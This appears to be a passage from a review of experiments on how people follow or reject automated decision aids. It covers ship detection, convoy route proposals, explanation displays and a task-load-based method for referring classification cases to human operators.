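Participants were only somewhat better than chance at knowing when to follow the aid, and they rejected right advice about as often as they accepted wrong advice. They found the hostile ship in at most 82 of 100 trials, even assuming they found it every time they overrode a wrong highlight. Someone who always followed the aid would have found it in 87. Making participants more sceptical might therefore have reduced misuse but still lowered their scores.

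The 71% may also be an overestimate of the aid's influence. The aid compared the other ships' movements with the participant's own. If a patrolling ship happened to move in the same direction as the participant, the participant could mistake it for a ship that was shadowing them, and the aid's algorithm could misclassify it in the same way. Some participants who agreed with the aid may therefore have picked the wrong ship on their own.

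Patton and colleagues consider the task demanding because people have to remember how several ships have moved. But every trial had six other ships, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow fewer wrong highlights with a lighter load. Patton's dissertation did vary the number of ships, but the increase it reported was in people switching on a similar aid, not in following its wrong highlights.

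### Does explaining the advice help?

Half of the participants in the hostile-ship experiment also saw a sentence explaining the highlight, such as the number of recent moves in which the ship had shadowed theirs. These participants followed 74% of wrong highlights, compared with 68% for those who saw no reason, but the difference was not significant. The explanation raised their trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

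Perhaps the sentence did not help because it covered only the highlighted ship. A participant who read that a ship had shadowed theirs in 10 of the last 15 moves could not tell whether another ship had done so in 9.

Explanations worked much better in the RoboLeader experiment that Wright and colleagues reported in 2017. Sixty participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through three missions, each lasting about half an hour. RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes in total, six of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and handled messages that arrived about every 30 seconds. Some messages reported that a hazard had cleared, so the convoy no longer needed to avoid it.

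The percentages below come from the average number of wrong and right proposals that each group of 20 accepted.

| Information shown with each proposal | Wrong proposals accepted | Right proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 54% | 93% |
| The reason | 19% | 91% |
| The reason and the age of the information | 44% | 94% |

When RoboLeader gave a reason for its proposals, operators accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones. The reasons probably made outdated proposals easier to recognise. If RoboLeader says it is proposing a detour because of fog, an operator who has read that the fog has cleared can see the mistake. Without the reason, the operator first has to work out which hazard prompted the proposal.

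Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute the decline to ambiguity. An operator who learns that a report is four hours old still doesn't know whether it is out of date.

The group that accepted the fewest wrong proposals also gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, although the difference was significant only against the group that saw how old the information was. In the hostile-ship experiment, the explanation increased trust but did not reduce misuse, so judging explanations by their effect on trust would have favored the less useful one.

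In a second experiment, where participants could also see hazards on the alternative route, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how many wrong proposals participants accepted. Explanations may therefore help most when operators would otherwise lack the information to judge a proposal.

Neither experiment tested whether reasons still help when operators get busier. In the first, participants had several tasks and 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, but the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so no other task needed attention while they decided. In a moving convoy, reading an explanation would take time away from watching for threats.

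### Explanations when time is short

People can decide faster when an automated aid explains more of its reasoning. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, 193 participants chose between uncrewed vehicles with an aid's advice. Those with the fuller display of the aid's reasoning took 13.5 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for those with the moderate display. They also rated their workload slightly lower, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6. Gegoff and colleagues credit the use of icons and graphs, since other experiments have mostly explained advice in text.

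Participants still misused the aids when they had the fuller display, accepting 24% of wrong plans from the less reliable aid and 35% from the more reliable one. With the moderate display, participants accepted 33% of the more reliable aid's wrong plans, so the extra information made almost no difference for that aid. This result would make sense if people seldom check a reliable aid, because they can't benefit from an explanation they don't examine.

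The rise from 24% to 35% is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to be for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The more reliable aid also made at most 12 errors in 120 missions, so each person's rate depends on only a few decisions.

These participants had up to 60 seconds per mission and no other task. Busier people might skip the explanation, or read it and have less time for the raw information. Patton and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, suggest that dividing attention could cancel the benefit of explanations on difficult tasks. Their own participants looked at the explanation at first, taking 2.3 seconds over the move on which it appeared compared with 1.7 seconds over the one before, but they did not choose more accurately.

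Explanations can also make people accept more suggestions without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. According to Gegoff and colleagues, some experiments have found that people used automation less accurately when displays gave them more information, because they became biased towards agreeing with it. If this bias grows with load, an explanation that helps in a quiet control room could do harm in a busy one. Researchers could test this by varying how long people have to decide, with and without explanations, and counting separately how many right and wrong suggestions they accept.

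Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised the workload of the 24 Army aviators who did four flight tasks at once. These displays added a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on or off. But the published averages, which combine voluntary and forced handovers, do not clearly support this conclusion.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
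|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the session, out of 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |

The workload ratings hardly differed. Of the ten measures that Vogl and colleagues combined, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly on their own. The researchers reversed the sign of both so that higher numbers would mean higher workload. In the table, which restores the original signs, aviators appear to have done better with the panel, although the text describes them as doing worse. Unless the published averages contain a mistake, the evidence that transparency increased workload is weak.

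Unlike the displays in the other experiments, the panel explained why the software suggested or imposed a handover, not whether a particular piece of advice was right. The researchers also did not count how often aviators accepted wrong advice.

### Limiting how many cases reach the operator

A designer can send a busy operator fewer cases instead of helping the operator check more suggestions. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) develops a method for choosing which cases to refer to the person when automation and a person share the work of classifying objects as hostile or harmless.

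The method needs three inputs:

- the probability, according to the automation, that each object is hostile
- the person's rates of correct detections and false alarms at each taskload
- the cost of a missed hostile object, a false alarm and a referral

For each possible number of referrals, the software calculates how much each case's expected cost would fall if the person decided it instead of the automation. It selects that many cases, choosing those with the largest reductions, and adds up those reductions. It then refers the group of cases with the largest total.

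For example, suppose a miss costs 12 points, a false alarm costs 8 and a referral costs nothing. An object has a 40% chance of being hostile. If the automation calls it harmless, the expected cost is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. If it calls the object hostile, the expected cost is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points. A person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time has an expected cost of

0.1 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.96 points

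so referring the case saves 3.84 points. Now suppose there are three other objects, with a 30%, 70% and 5% chance of being hostile, and the person makes more errors as the number of referrals grows. The error rates in the table are invented.

| Cases referred | Person's error rate | Total expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 20% | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 40% | −3.7 points |

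The best choice is to refer the objects with a 40% and a 30% chance of being hostile. The automation keeps the one with a 70% chance because the person's time is more useful on less certain cases.

To measure how taskload affects accuracy, Kaza and colleagues gave people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in two minutes on a simulated radar screen. Participants followed rules that, applied correctly, would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. The software randomly classified any objects they left unclassified.

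A simple model in which each case takes 12 seconds came close to the measured accuracy. Someone with 15 objects would finish 10 and leave 5 to chance, so the share of hostile objects identified would be

(10 × 87% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 15 ≈ 75%

By the same calculation, false alarms would rise from 4.6% to about 20%. Accuracy in the model therefore falls because people run out of time, not because they become careless with the cases they finish.

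The researchers excluded 10 of the 28 participants in this experiment for completing less than 55% of their cases. A heavy load probably affected these people most. Excluding them may overstate how well operators cope, in which case the method would refer too many cases.

A second experiment, with 14 valid participants, compared the new method with one that always referred seven random cases from a batch of 30. The new method rarely referred more than nine. It led to significantly lower costs from wrong classifications, but this may not be because it adjusted the number of referrals from batch to batch, since it also chose the cases more intelligently.

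The researchers' computer simulations suggest that choosing which cases to refer mattered more than varying how many. The full method cost at least 15% less than random referral, but it did almost no better than a method that chose cases intelligently and always referred the same number. This simpler method still took taskload into account, because its fixed number depended on how the person's accuracy changed with load.

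Kaza and colleagues did not show participants the automation's answers to the referred cases, so participants could not accept a wrong one. Nobody checks the automation's decisions on the remaining cases, however. If a control room showed operators an answer with each referred case, its designers would have to measure accuracy again. Some operators would follow wrong answers, and they might do so more often with 15 cases than with 6.
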